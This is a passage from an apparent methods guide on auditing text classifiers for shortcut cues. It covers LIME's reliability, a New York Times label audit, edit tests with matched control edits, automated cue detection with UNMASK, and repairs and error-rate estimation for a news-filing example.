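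Explaining the 40 misfiled stories with 5,000 copies each takes 200,000 queries, five times the number of stories the news service receives in a month. If the owner limits queries, an outside auditor has to use fewer copies, which makes the explanations less consistent, according to *BayLIME* (2020). Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, survey the many variants of LIME that try to fix such problems, and note that improving one property can make another worse.

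The explanation also varies with the width. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" counted against the prediction at a width of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width, and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

An auditor should therefore run LIME several times on each story, with at least two widths, and keep only the words that are always near the top. Deleting those words from the full story is a useful quick check that they matter together, but it doesn't replace edit tests and control edits. When the eli5 tutorial deleted six words from a message about kidney stones, the score for the medical label fell from 0.995 to 0.376.

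### Whether explanations reveal unsuspected shortcuts

If the auditor already suspects that the classifier relies on club names, LIME is one of several ways to check. LIME would be more valuable if it could reveal a shortcut nobody had thought of.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and its accuracy was 94%. LIME's explanation of one prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message headers that have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. Many researchers had published classifiers for the same task without noticing that these classifiers would not work on other data.

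They then asked crowd workers to improve this classifier. The workers saw ten explanations of ten words each and marked the words they thought the classifier shouldn't use. After three rounds, about 11 minutes of work in total, the retrained classifiers did much better on a new collection of religious and atheist websites. Nobody had told the workers which words were misleading, so this is good evidence that people can recognise an unsuspected shortcut when they see one. But "Posting" is an easier case than "Rovers", which is less conspicuous in a story about Rovers and requires the reader to notice that it counts towards the wrong label.

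In their best-known experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 12 mentioned snow as something the classifier might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations of the same pictures, 25 mentioned it, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. However, the experiment had no comparison group that looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, and nearly half of the students had already thought of snow.

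Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They planted shortcuts in image classifiers, such as a hospital tag on X-rays of children's hands, and made sure that the classifiers relied on them. They also trained normal classifiers that did not rely on these shortcuts. They tested several kinds of explanation, though not LIME, and most needed access to the model's internals.

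The explanations usually marked the tag when the researchers knew about it and looked at X-rays that had it, but gave no clear sign of a problem when they looked only at X-rays without it. Some methods also marked the tag when the classifier was not using it.

They then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. Only some participants knew that there might be a shortcut. No explanation method led the others to clearly reject the faulty classifier. Only one method succeeded with those who knew, and it requires the user to name the suspected concept in advance.

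These results are a good reason not to rely on explanations alone, but the news auditor is in a better position than Adebayo and colleagues' participants. The auditor starts from stories that the classifier got wrong, and 30 of the 40 contain the cue. Searching explanations for randomly chosen stories would be harder, because few of them would name a club and belong under Business. LIME should also be less likely to mark a word that the classifier ignores, since it measures how the score changes when words are removed, although it did mark "sell" and "bonds" in the example above.

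*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation methods on this task. But even if a method scores well, people may not notice the evidence in its explanations, so the doubts raised by the study of 200 people remain.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested LIME in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, which provides the most relevant evidence for text. They added artificial words to some of the training texts so that the words determined the label. The label depended on a single word, on a word that counted only if a second was present, or on the order of two words. Classifiers trained on these texts scored almost 100% on test texts where only the planted words gave the answer, while classifiers trained on the original texts scored 50%. This showed that the first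 group relied on the planted words.

With 1,000 copies per text, LIME placed the following shares of the planted words at the top of its list for BERT:

| Texts | One word | Word that needs a second | Two words in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 97% | 87% | 77% |
| Long film reviews | 99% | 75% | 70% |
| Wikipedia comments | 98% | 58% | 75% |

LIME was therefore very good at finding single words and less reliable with pairs. It could score 50% on pairs by always finding one word and never the other, so the 58% is a poor result. Using 3,000 copies made little difference, but with 100 copies the share for single words in Wikipedia comments fell to 67%.

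The experiment measured which words LIME ranked highest, but not whether a person would notice the planted ones. Those were strings such as "#0", which would stand out in any list, while real club names may not. Another method did better than LIME on BERT, but it requires access to the model's internals. The methods can also give contradictory results. In one film review, another method ranked the name "eastwood" as the most important word and LIME ranked it as the least important, so a developer who suspected that names affected the prediction would not have known which method to believe.

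### An audit of a New York Times classifier

In *Impacts of Racial Bias in Historical Training Data for News AI*, Bhargava, Jespersen and colleagues (2025) used LIME to audit a news classifier from their own research on journalism. The classifier was trained on New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007 and can give an article several of 600 topic labels. One label is "blacks", a term the researchers found antiquated, and they wanted to know what the classifier had learned to associate with it.

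The newspaper had given this label to 22,332 articles, or 1.2% of the collection. The label had a correlation of 0.82 with the presence of the word "blacks" in an article. It also often appeared with labels for discrimination, politics, education and elections.

They used four sets of articles:

| Set | Articles | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | Random training articles with the label "blacks" |
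| B | 5,000 | Random training articles without it |
| C | 437 | All articles from selected Black US media outlets in April 2023 |
| D | 8,163 | All articles from selected national US outlets in April 2023 |

Bhargava and colleagues expected high scores in Set A and, to a lesser extent, in Set C, since the editors of those outlets presumably choose subjects that matter to Black readers. They used a threshold of 0.2, which their research tool already used to decide when to display a label. Among articles above the threshold, those in Set C scored lower than those in the other three sets. Bhargava and colleagues suggest that the writing in these outlets differs from that in the training data.

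Bhargava and colleagues then took 20 random articles with scores above 0.2 from each set and ran LIME on them with 1,000 altered copies of each. For each set, they averaged the numbers LIME gave to the ten most influential words in each article. Words such as "racial" and "racism" raised the score, as did "Hispanic", "minorities" and "women". No words for Asian Americans, Jewish people or LGBTQ+ people appeared. They note that this could be an accident of the sample, or the newspaper may have written about these groups differently or less often.

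The researchers also read the 25 articles with the highest scores in each set. For each article, one researcher recorded its subject, whether it was about a Black person or community, and whether it used the word "black" or "blacks". Many articles in Sets A and D were about the police, juries and lawsuits, and racism was a common theme. Articles in Set B covered a wider range of subjects, most often history and educational institutions. Set C had fewer stories about the police and more about individuals and systemic harms.

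Finally, they picked eight recent articles by hand to test suspicions raised by the earlier steps, and give results for six:

| Subject | Outlet | Score for "blacks" |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Asian discrimination during the pandemic | CNN | 0.04 |
| Anti-Asian discrimination during the pandemic | Fox News | 0.35 |
| Black Lives Matter (three articles) | CNN (two), Fox News (one) | 0.65–0.77 |
| Fundraising by Black Lives Matter | Fox News | 0.02 |

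The Fox News story on anti-Asian discrimination passed the threshold mainly because it contained the word "racism", while the classifier labelled the CNN story as health news. In the three Black Lives Matter stories with high scores, the strongest word was "Black". The fourth scored lower because it mostly used the abbreviation "BLM", which the classifier could not have learned from training articles published before 2008. Bhargava and colleagues conclude that the label responds to the word "racism" whichever group a story is about, but misses stories about racism that use other words.

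### How strong the evidence is

The audit found a believable fault, and its findings about single words are the most convincing. LIME is good at finding single words, and "racism" is a plausible cue given the labels that appeared together in the training data. The lower-ranked words in the averaged lists deserve less confidence, because Bhargava and colleagues used a fifth of the default number of copies, on news articles that may be long, and report no repeated runs. They acknowledge that their classifier may not fit LIME's assumption that words have separate, additive effects.

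All the articles in the main LIME analysis had scores above 0.2, so the analysis could show which words led the classifier to apply the label but not why it missed other articles. The only evidence on missed articles comes from the hand-picked examples, where one of the four Black Lives Matter stories fell below the threshold. The researchers chose these articles because they suspected errors, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often the classifier misses such stories. Even if the four had been a random sample, the 95% interval for that rate would run from about 5% to 70%.

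The comparisons between articles are also weak evidence about the cause, because two reports on anti-Asian discrimination from different outlets differ in much more than one word. LIME helps because it deletes words within a single article, but a more direct test would be to replace "BLM" with "Black Lives Matter" in the fundraising story and see whether its score rises above 0.2.

Savage (2025) overstates the results in *How dated social beliefs enter modern news analysis through AI tools*, a summary published by the research project Media Cloud. Savage reports that the classifier automatically flagged articles with words such as "racial" or "minorities" and entirely missed stories that referred only to "BLM". The results support the first claim only as an average tendency. The second claim is based on a single article, which used the abbreviation mostly but not exclusively.

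The close reading has a different problem because the sets differ in size. The top 25 articles are the top 0.5% of Sets A and B and the top 0.3% of Set D, but almost 6% of Set C. Reading further down a ranking normally turns up lower scores and more varied subjects, which may explain part of the contrast between the Black media outlets and the national ones. Taking the same percentage from each set would have been fairer, although the top 0.5% of Set C is only two articles.

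Nobody used a written rule to decide which articles in Sets C and D should have the label, so an error rate can't be calculated and some of the expected results are open to dispute. For example, an article in a Black newspaper may be about a local election or a recipe, in which case a low score for "blacks" would be correct. The 600 labels also included none for Asian Americans, because the newspaper that assigned the labels had used those too seldom. The classifier therefore had no suitable label for the group in the two stories about anti-Asian discrimination, whatever it had learned about the word "racism".

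Bhargava and colleagues had the training data as well as the classifier's inputs and outputs. Someone who could only submit articles and see their scores could have repeated the LIME runs on Sets C and D, the close reading of those sets and the tests on the six chosen articles, and would have found the same scores. But Sets A and B, the correlation of 0.82 and the counts of labels that appeared together all came from the training data. Without that data, an outside auditor could have reported that "racism" raises the score for "blacks", but could only have guessed that the newspaper's labelling was the reason.

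## Testing whether the cue changes the prediction

The classifier labelled 60% of Business stories as Sports when they named a club, league or stadium, compared with 2.2% when they did not. But a classifier that ignored club names and responded only to words that often accompany them, such as "season" and "fans", could produce the same figures.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, created this problem on purpose. They studied a reward model, which scores the quality of writing, and added typing errors to film reviews that started with a vowel. The model gave lower scores to reviews with typing errors, and its scores should not have depended on the first letter. But comparing average scores made it look as if starting with a vowel lowered the score, and the apparent effect grew as they added more errors. They also tested a sentiment classifier on reviews chosen so that the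 long ones were mostly positive, which made length appear to affect its predictions. Collecting more reviews in the same way would not have corrected either result.

### How an edit test works

An edit test avoids this problem by changing only the cue in a story. If the auditor replaces the club's name, words such as "season" and "fans" stay the same, so they can't explain a change in the prediction.

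*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) describes a related use of edits. Crowd workers revised texts so that a different label became correct, for example by making a letter more positive. A good classifier should change its prediction after such a revision, but not after the edits in an edit test, which leave the correct label unchanged.

In the news audit, the auditor first resubmits the 30 misfiled stories unchanged, to make sure that the classifier still labels them Sports. Suppose that all 30 name at least one club. The auditor then makes two new versions of each story:

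| Version | Opening sentence | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Rovers will sell bonds to pay for a new stadium | Business |
| Cue edit | Corbell Estates will sell bonds to pay for a new stadium | Business |
| Control edit | Wanderers will sell bonds to pay for a new stadium | Business |

The control edit replaces one club's name with another's, in the same places and the same number of times. The classifier labelled all 30 original stories Sports, so any change of label could only be away from Sports. A story with nearly equal Sports and Business scores might change label after almost any edit. Without the control edits, the auditor would count such stories as evidence that the club's name affects the label.

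If the auditor replaced the club's name with that of a famous bank, the bank's name might itself raise the Business score, and the test would then exaggerate the effect of the club's name. It is safer to use several invented or little-known companies, or to add a version with a vague phrase such as "the organisation". Even a vague phrase may have some effect, and Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* that a truly neutral replacement may be impossible to find.

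Finally, a reviewer labels the edited stories under the written rule without knowing which version is which. If an edit has changed the correct label, the auditor has to repair or discard that edit.

### The result for the misfiled stories

Replacing the club's name with a company's turned 21 of the 30 stories to Business. The control edit turned 2. One story changed under both edits, which gives this table:

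| | Business after control edit | Still Sports after control edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business after cue edit | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| Still Sports after cue edit | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 2 | 28 | 30 |

The usual test for such pairs is McNemar's test. It ignores the nine stories that responded in the same way to both edits, because they give no information about which edit had more effect. The other 21 are the discordant pairs, of which 20 changed only after the cue edit and 1 changed only after the control edit. If the two edits were equally likely to change a prediction, each discordant pair would be like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 1, in either direction, is

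p = 2 × (1 + 21) ÷ 2²¹ ≈ 0.00002

The 1 is the number of ways to get no pairs on the smaller side, and the 21 is the number of ways to get exactly one. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference. The auditor noticed the club names in these same 30 stories, but this is less of a problem than it was for the two-by-two table, because the predictions on the edited versions are new data.

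### Adding a club's name to other stories

Replacing the name tests whether the misfiled stories would have gone to Sports without it. To test whether the name can cause the error in an ordinary business story, the auditor draws 100 correctly filed Business stories that name no club and adds a short phrase to each, such as "a supplier to Rovers". The matched control phrase is "a supplier to Corbell Estates". Neither phrase changes the main event, so the correct label is still Business.

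The club's name changed the classifier's prediction to Sports for 18 of the 100 stories, and the company's name did so for 1. The p-value for this difference is below 0.0001 whether or not that one story is among the 18. The 95% confidence interval for the 18% rate is 12% to 27%.

A single mention of a club can therefore be enough to make the classifier misfile a story, but usually isn't. The 18% is much lower than the 60% error rate for stories that name a club, league or stadium. Real stories about clubs repeat the name and contain other sporting words, and both may add to the effect. An auditor who reported the 60% as the effect of a club's name would overstate it.

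The 18% also depends on which stories the auditor chose. The prediction would change more easily for stories with a Business score only just above the Sports score, so the auditor should choose the 100 stories at random.

### What the other nine stories suggest

Nine of the 30 misfiled stories stayed under Sports after the club's name was removed. One of them changed category after the control edit, so its original scores were probably close. The other eight stayed under Sports after both edits.

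Other words may have kept the nine stories in their original class. The auditor replaced the club's name but left the names of leagues and stadiums, and either the club's name or these other names may be enough for the prediction, as in the LIME example with "Rovers" and "stadium". The auditor can test this by changing all the sporting names in the nine stories and comparing the result with a control edit that makes the same number of changes. A missed nickname would have a similar effect, so the auditor can also search the edited stories for "the Reds" or "the club".

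The whole group of 50 Business stories that name a club, league or stadium also suggests that something other than the club's name contributes to the fault. If replacing club names moved none of the 20 correctly filed stories to Sports, the classifier would still misfile 9 of the 50 (18%), compared with 2.2% of stories that name no club, league or stadium.

The name may also have lowered the Sports score without changing the label. Suppose one story's Sports score falls from 0.98 to 0.90 and another's from 0.55 to 0.20. The second change looks over four times as large, but scores have less room to move near 0 and 1. Log-odds allow for this:

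log-odds = log(score ÷ (1 − score))

On this scale the falls are 1.7 and 1.6, so the name had about the same effect in both stories, although only one changed label. An auditor who can see only labels would count one success and one failure. Matton and colleagues measure a shortcut's strength as the average change in log-odds when they edit the cue.

### An automated version

Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK system automates the whole process, from proposing cues to testing them with edits. Their main experiment used the language-inference dataset MNLI.

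GPT-4o read 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposed surface patterns that seemed unnecessary for the task. It wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. For example, one line returns true if the hypothesis is more than 1.5 times as long as the premise. Code gives the same answer every time. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether a set of trial patterns was present and agreed with the code 94% of the time overall, but only 85% when a pattern combined several conditions.

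GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and removing duplicates left 395. Qwen3-32B then checked each pattern's code against its description, which left 301. Merging patterns that matched mostly the same examples left 172. The system then applied the statistical tests described earlier, including the retest on held-out examples, and kept the ten patterns with the best combination of strength, coverage and precision.

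The next step was a quick screening of each model's predictions. If a model treats "never" as a sign of contradiction, it should predict contradiction too often for pairs that contain "never" but are not contradictions. All ten cues passed this screening for both BERT and RoBERTa.

The edits came last. GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove a cue while keeping the correct label, and the code checked that the predicate had become false. Qwen3-32B then labelled the new pair without seeing the intended label. If the two labels differed, GPT-4o received feedback and tried again. For each accepted edit, the system calculated the change in the model's score for the label linked with the cue:

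Δp = score after the edit − score before the edit

A negative number means that removing the cue lowered the score. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a cue as used if removing it lowered the score by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired t-test gave a p-value below 0.01. The t-test divides the average change by its standard error. One full run, including the edits, cost about $10 in language model fees.

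### What the edits showed

This table shows which cues the edits confirmed for each model. The average changes appear to be those for BERT:

| Cue | Linked label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average change (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Over 50% of words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Yes | Yes |
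| Word overlap above 40% | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "Never", "nothing" or similar in one sentence only | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis much longer than premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| "There" or "is" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
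| "And" or "but" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | Yes | No |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "Always" or "every" in premise, "never" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | No | No |

The odds ratio predicts these results poorly. The three cues with the largest effects all have odds ratios between 3 and 3.5. RoBERTa also passed the screening for all ten cues, but the edits confirmed only six. A strong link between a cue and a model's own predictions is therefore not enough to show that the model uses the cue.

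The cue with an odds ratio of 10 is better described as "not confirmed" than as "not used". Ravuru and Srivastava consider its result consistent with the models not using it, but its average change of −7.4 points was larger than those of two cues that BERT was judged to use. It missed their threshold because it was tested on only 27 pairs, too few for a reliable answer. They put the chance of detecting an effect of that size at 34%. With the same amount of variation, about 120 pairs would be needed for an 80% chance of passing the threshold.

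The nine confirmed cues should not count as nine separate faults either. Three are versions of word overlap, and when several cues occurred in one example, GPT-4o tried to remove them together. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the change in score is then an upper limit on the contribution of any one cue. They checked this separately on toxic comments, where all ten cues passed when removed together, but with BERT, one of them, the use of interjections, failed when GPT-4o removed it alone.

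They also tried the system on film reviews, using BERT. Words such as "superb" and "terrible" were strongly linked to the label, but the edits confirmed none of the 13 cues they tested, and the average changes were less than 1 point. They say this is expected, since sentiment words express what the task measures. The test shows only that BERT didn't need these particular words. It may still use them, because an edit that removes "superb" must leave the review positive, so other praise has to remain, and BERT may respond to that instead.

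### How far to trust the automated edits

A reviewer read 100 of the accepted edits and found that the correct label was unchanged in 94 and the cue was gone in 98. Qwen3-32B had done much worse in an earlier trial, agreeing with the majority of human annotators on only 80.3% of 1,350 examples, but Ravuru and Srivastava had taken those examples from a collection on which people often disagree.

Five of the six label failures were among the 50 language-inference edits, a failure rate of 10%. This could matter for the weaker cues. If an edit turns a contradiction into a neutral pair, a good model should give contradiction a lower score. If that happened in 10% of the edits and lowered the score by 50 points each time, it would lower the average score by 5 points, which is most of the effect for a cue with an average change of −6.7. The true contribution is probably smaller, because the five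 failures were borderline cases, such as "never" becoming "rarely".

The code can also accept an edit that leaves the cue in place. In one published example, the original hypothesis says that "neither" of two kinds of temple may take a certain form because "no one" knows the style. The edited version says that they "cannot" take it. The predicate for negation lists "can't" but not "cannot", so the code counts the negation as removed. The small blinders in the Clever Hans trials had the same weakness. Here it would make a model seem less dependent on negation than it is.

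Ravuru and Srivastava report no control edits, which is a more serious gap. They chose examples whose correct label was the one linked with the cue, and the models probably already gave that label a high score in most of them. Almost any disturbance would then be more likely to lower the score than to raise it. It is somewhat reassuring that similar edits barely changed the scores on film reviews, and that the edits for "there" or "is" with "no" or "none" lowered BERT's score but had almost no effect on RoBERTa's. But neither result shows how much of a 7-point fall came from the cue and how much from the rewriting.

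An outside auditor can use most of this method without training data. UNMASK uses training examples to propose cues, training labels to test how each cue is linked to each label, and training examples again for the screening. An auditor can substitute logged stories, predictions and reference labels, though the statistics would then describe live traffic rather than the data the model learned from. The edit tests need only some texts that contain the cue, the ability to submit edited versions and, to calculate Δp, the model's scores. The repairs described below need the training data and the model itself.

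### When an edit changes more than the cue

A program can swap one name for another without changing anything else, but many cues aren't names. Testing whether sporting metaphors lead the classifier to choose Sports requires rewriting whole sentences, and a language model that rewrites them may change other things too.

In the experiment with vowels, Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to change only how a review began, but found that it also corrected the typing errors. One review full of errors began with "It" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o's version began with "Great" and scored −5.6, which made it look as if the vowel had lowered the score by 2 points.

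Their solution is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o removes the cue, then restores it in its own version, and the comparison uses only the two rewritten texts:

effect of cue = score with cue removed and restored − score with cue removed

When GPT-4o put "It" back at the start of the corrected review, the score stayed at −5.6, so the estimated effect was zero. Across all the reviews, this method gave an effect close to zero no matter how many errors the researchers had added. Comparing the original with a single rewrite gave a false effect that grew with the number of errors.

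The method works if rewriting makes the same kinds of unwanted changes when adding the cue as when removing it, and if those changes have the same effect on the score whether or not the cue is present. Correcting typing errors probably meets the first condition. Removing metaphors may not, because a language model might shorten a story when taking them out and lengthen it when putting them back. The auditor can check for this by comparing the two rewritten versions on features such as length.

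Double rewriting matters less when the classifier is insensitive to the unwanted changes. In the test of whether review length affects the sentiment classifier, single and double rewrites both gave effects near zero, though the single-rewrite estimate drifted as length and sentiment became more closely linked. Producing both kinds of rewrite for 25,000 film reviews cost about $60, so doing the same for an audit of a few hundred stories would cost little.

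A control edit serves a similar purpose if the same person or model makes both edits. If GPT-4o removes the metaphors in one version, it should also rewrite the same number of ordinary sentences in another. Any general tidying will then affect both versions.

### When the edited text is unnatural

*DISCO* (Zhang, Setty and colleagues, 2024) tests suspicious phrases by putting them in different texts. It collects phrases from the training data that often occur with a certain predicted label, inserts each one into texts on which the classifier is almost undecided, and keeps the phrase if the average score for that label is above 0.7. The insertion can produce text that nobody would write, and a classifier may respond strangely to such text.

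This check removed very different shares of the suspects:

| Dataset | Phrases linked with a prediction | Phrases that passed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 67 | 17 |
| Long film reviews | 228 | 154 |
| Questions about a passage | 130 | 127 |
| Climate claims | 79 | 77 |

For short film reviews, three quarters of the phrases linked to a prediction did not produce it when inserted into other texts, which supports the case against relying on correlations. The high pass rates elsewhere are harder to interpret. The program inserts phrases without regard to grammar, and one resulting text includes "the cinematography and general beauty of this part 't seem to breathtaking". A phrase that changes the score in a text like this might have less effect in a real review. Predictions are also easiest to change for texts on which the classifier is undecided.

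Still, the method can find real shortcuts. When Zhang and colleagues planted artificial phrases in most of the training texts and linked them strongly to one label, the method found the phrases in every dataset except the short film reviews.

Matched control edits are the best protection against this problem too. In the insertion test, the phrase about the company, Corbell Estates, was as awkward as the one about the club, Rovers. If the awkwardness had caused the changes, the company phrase would have moved about as many stories to Sports as the club phrase did.

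This protection is weaker if only the cue edit makes the story absurd. A property company can plausibly build a stadium, but not sign a goalkeeper. If a story's details fit only a club, the auditor should look for a more suitable replacement. If there isn't one, the auditor should drop the story and report how many were dropped for this reason. If a language model writes the edits, its instructions should allow it to return "no sensible edit". A second reader can then judge whether the remaining stories could pass as real news.

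### Using confirmed cues to repair a model

Once edits have confirmed a cue, developers can also use its predicate to help repair the model. Ravuru and Srivastava used their predicates to sort the training data into groups, such as contradictions with and without a negation, and gave these groups to several existing repair methods.

On language inference, the best results came from a method that first trains a simple model on the cues alone, so that the main model learns less from them. This method raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6% on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that are difficult for models that rely on words the two sentences share. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples fell by less than 1.2 points.

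Retraining only the model's last layer on groups of equal size worked better on toxic comments. BERT's accuracy in its worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while its average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. The published worst-group result for the same method with hand-labelled groups is 70.1%, so the automatic predicates were about as useful as human labels. But the same method lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary language-inference examples by 3.4 points without a worthwhile benefit, so a repair that works on one task may fail on another.

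Edit tests also showed that the repairs were incomplete. Ravuru and Srivastava tested the repaired models on edited examples they had kept out of the training data. In BERT, retraining the last layer reduced the average effect of the language-inference cues by about 62%.

A news service that can't retrain its classifier can apply the edits to incoming stories instead. Matton and colleagues make a version of each input for every value of the cue and average the model's scores. They tested this on six language models that they had trained to tell whether a biography described an attorney or a paralegal. Gender was strongly linked to occupation in the training data, and they reversed that link in the test data. Simple averaging raised the AUC from 0.27 to 0.91, close to the 0.94 of models trained on balanced data. For models that hadn't been trained on the skewed data, it rose only from 0.76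 to 0.79, so the benefit depends mostly on how strongly a model relies on the cue.

Averaging won't necessarily correct the label. If a story about Rovers has a Sports score of 0.90 and the version about Corbell Estates has 0.20, the average is 0.55 and the story still goes to Sports. Matton and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, averaging with fixed weights ranks inputs in the best possible order but can leave the scores too high or too low. The news service would have to set a new threshold for Sports, using stories with reference labels, and edit every incoming story that names a club, including genuine match reports.

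## Estimating how often the fault occurs and retesting after a repair

The edit tests showed that a club's name can move a business story to Sports. The auditor chose which stories to edit, so those tests can't show how many stories the Business feed loses. To estimate that, the auditor returns to the random sample of 2,000 stories. In that sample, 30 stories name a club, league or stadium and belong under Business, but the classifier labelled them Sports. That is 1.5% of the sample, or about 600 of the 40,000 stories in a month.

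The Wilson method gives a 95% interval of roughly 420 to 850 stories a month. Many textbooks instead add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, which would give 390 to 810. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show that this simpler interval is unreliable even in cases where textbooks call it safe. They recommend the Wilson interval for small samples and the similar Agresti-Coull interval for larger ones, though these two intervals are almost identical here.

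The club's name may not have caused all 600 errors. In the edit tests, replacing it with a company's name moved 19 more of the 30 stories to Business than the control edit did, so the same replacement would perhaps have moved 400 of the 600. As with the earlier estimates, the interval doesn't allow for wrong reference labels or an unusual month.

### When the mix of stories changes

The monthly figure is the product of three numbers, which are the volume of stories, the share that falls in the slice, and the error rate within it:

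40,000 × 2.5% × 60% = 600

The share can change quickly. Under the written rule, player transfers are Sports, but a transfer season also brings business stories about clubs' loans and share prices. The table assumes that error rates inside and outside the slice stay the same, and that the classifier made no other errors in the slice:

| Month | Share of stories in the slice | Misfiled stories | Overall accuracy |
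|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 1% | 240 | 92.8% |
| Sampled month | 2.5% | 600 | 92.0% |
| Transfer season | 5% | 1,200 | 90.7% |

If the vendor released a new version just as the transfer season ended, the number of misfiled stories could halve even if the classifier had not improved. The auditor should therefore compare versions by their error rate within the slice. Stories about club finance probably mention more players during a transfer season, so that rate may change too, and it is worth checking a few dozen new stories.

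A better count of the slice also narrows the estimate. Suppose a language model tags all the month's stories, people check a sample of the tags, and the slice contains 1,000 stories. The earlier retest found 60 errors in 100 fresh stories, so the estimate is still 600 errors, but the interval shrinks to about 500 to 690, ignoring any tagging mistakes.

### What to record

A finding should contain enough detail for someone else to repeat the work:

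| Entry | News example |
|---|---|
| Predicate | Belongs under Business by the written rule, and names a sports club, league or stadium |
| Error | Labelled Sports |
| Error rate with the cue | 30 of 50, or 60% (46% to 72%) |
| Error rate without it | 10 of 450, or 2.2% (1.2% to 4.0%) |
| Frequency | 1.5% of all stories, about 600 a month (420 to 850) |
| Replacing the club's name | 21 of 30 moved to Business; control edit, 2 of 30 |
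| Adding a club's name | 18 of 100 moved to Sports; control edit, 1 of 100 |
| Examples | Three misfiled stories and two correctly filed ones, with all their scores |
| Version and dates | Classifier 3.2; March stories; edits run on 9 April |

The correctly filed examples show that not every story about a club is misfiled. The version matters because the same test may give a different result on a later version. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, recommend recording a model identifier and the time of each run, since the provider of a hosted model can change it without changing its name. If the classifier is a language model that follows written instructions, the record should include the instructions too.

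### Repairs without retraining

A news service that rents its classifier can still change what happens after each prediction. It could add a rule that files a story under Business if the classifier chose Sports and the text contains both a club's name and a financial term such as "bonds", "shares" or "takeover". Suppose this rule applies to 39 of the 2,000 stories: 24 of the 30 misfiled stories, and 15 genuine sports stories, such as match reports that mention a new owner.

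The service could instead send those 39 stories to an editor. That would be 780 stories a month, or 13 hours' work at a minute each. The editor's decisions would also provide new reference labels.

It could also raise the threshold for Sports to 0.8, so that a story with a lower Sports score gets its next most likely label. If 9 of the 30 misfiled stories and 40 of the 380 correctly labelled Sports stories score below 0.8, the change would give those 40 stories a wrong label.

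| Repair | Misfiled stories corrected, of 30 | Correct Sports stories spoiled, of 380 | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing rule | 24 | 15 | Little after set-up |
| Higher Sports threshold | Up to 9 | 40 | Little after set-up |
| Human review | 24 | 0, if the editor is right | 13 hours a month |
| Report to the vendor | Unknown until the next version | Unknown | A few hours |

A higher threshold works best for errors with scores close to the threshold, but the classifier makes many of these errors with high confidence. Human review does the least harm here, and the service can handle the extra work because few inputs are affected.

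The first three repairs leave the fault in the classifier. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an article on testing language models, likewise distinguishes measures around a model, such as filtering its outputs, from a cause that may lie in the model itself. A routing rule based on a list of clubs will miss a newly founded club or a nickname. Reporting the fault to the vendor may lead to a proper repair, but the vendor decides whether and when to make it.

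Developers who can retrain the classifier can add examples of the stories it misfiles to the training data. This approach improved Menon and Srivastava's classifiers, while Ravuru and Srivastava's repairs reduced reliance on shortcuts without removing it. The added stories should include both match reports that mention money and business stories that name clubs. Otherwise, the classifier may learn that a club's name together with a sum of money means Business. The developers must also keep the test stories out of the training data.

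### Errors that a repair moves elsewhere

The routing rule raises overall accuracy slightly, but it also creates a new fault:

| | Before | With the routing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Business stories labelled Sports | 40 | 16 |
| Sports stories labelled Business | 6 | 21 |
| All errors | 160 | 151 |
| Overall accuracy | 92.0% | 92.5% |

Readers of the Business feed would get back 480 of the missing stories each month, but would also see about 420 sports stories there instead of 120. The auditor can find both changes by comparing the two confusion tables cell by cell.

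Totals can hide such changes even within one cell, because new errors may replace old ones, so it is better to compare the two versions' predictions for each story. A negative flip is a story that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) measures negative flips as a share of all test cases, here 15 in 2,000, or 0.75%. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the cases that the old version got right, here 15 in 1,840, or 0.82%. An auditor should state which definition a report uses.

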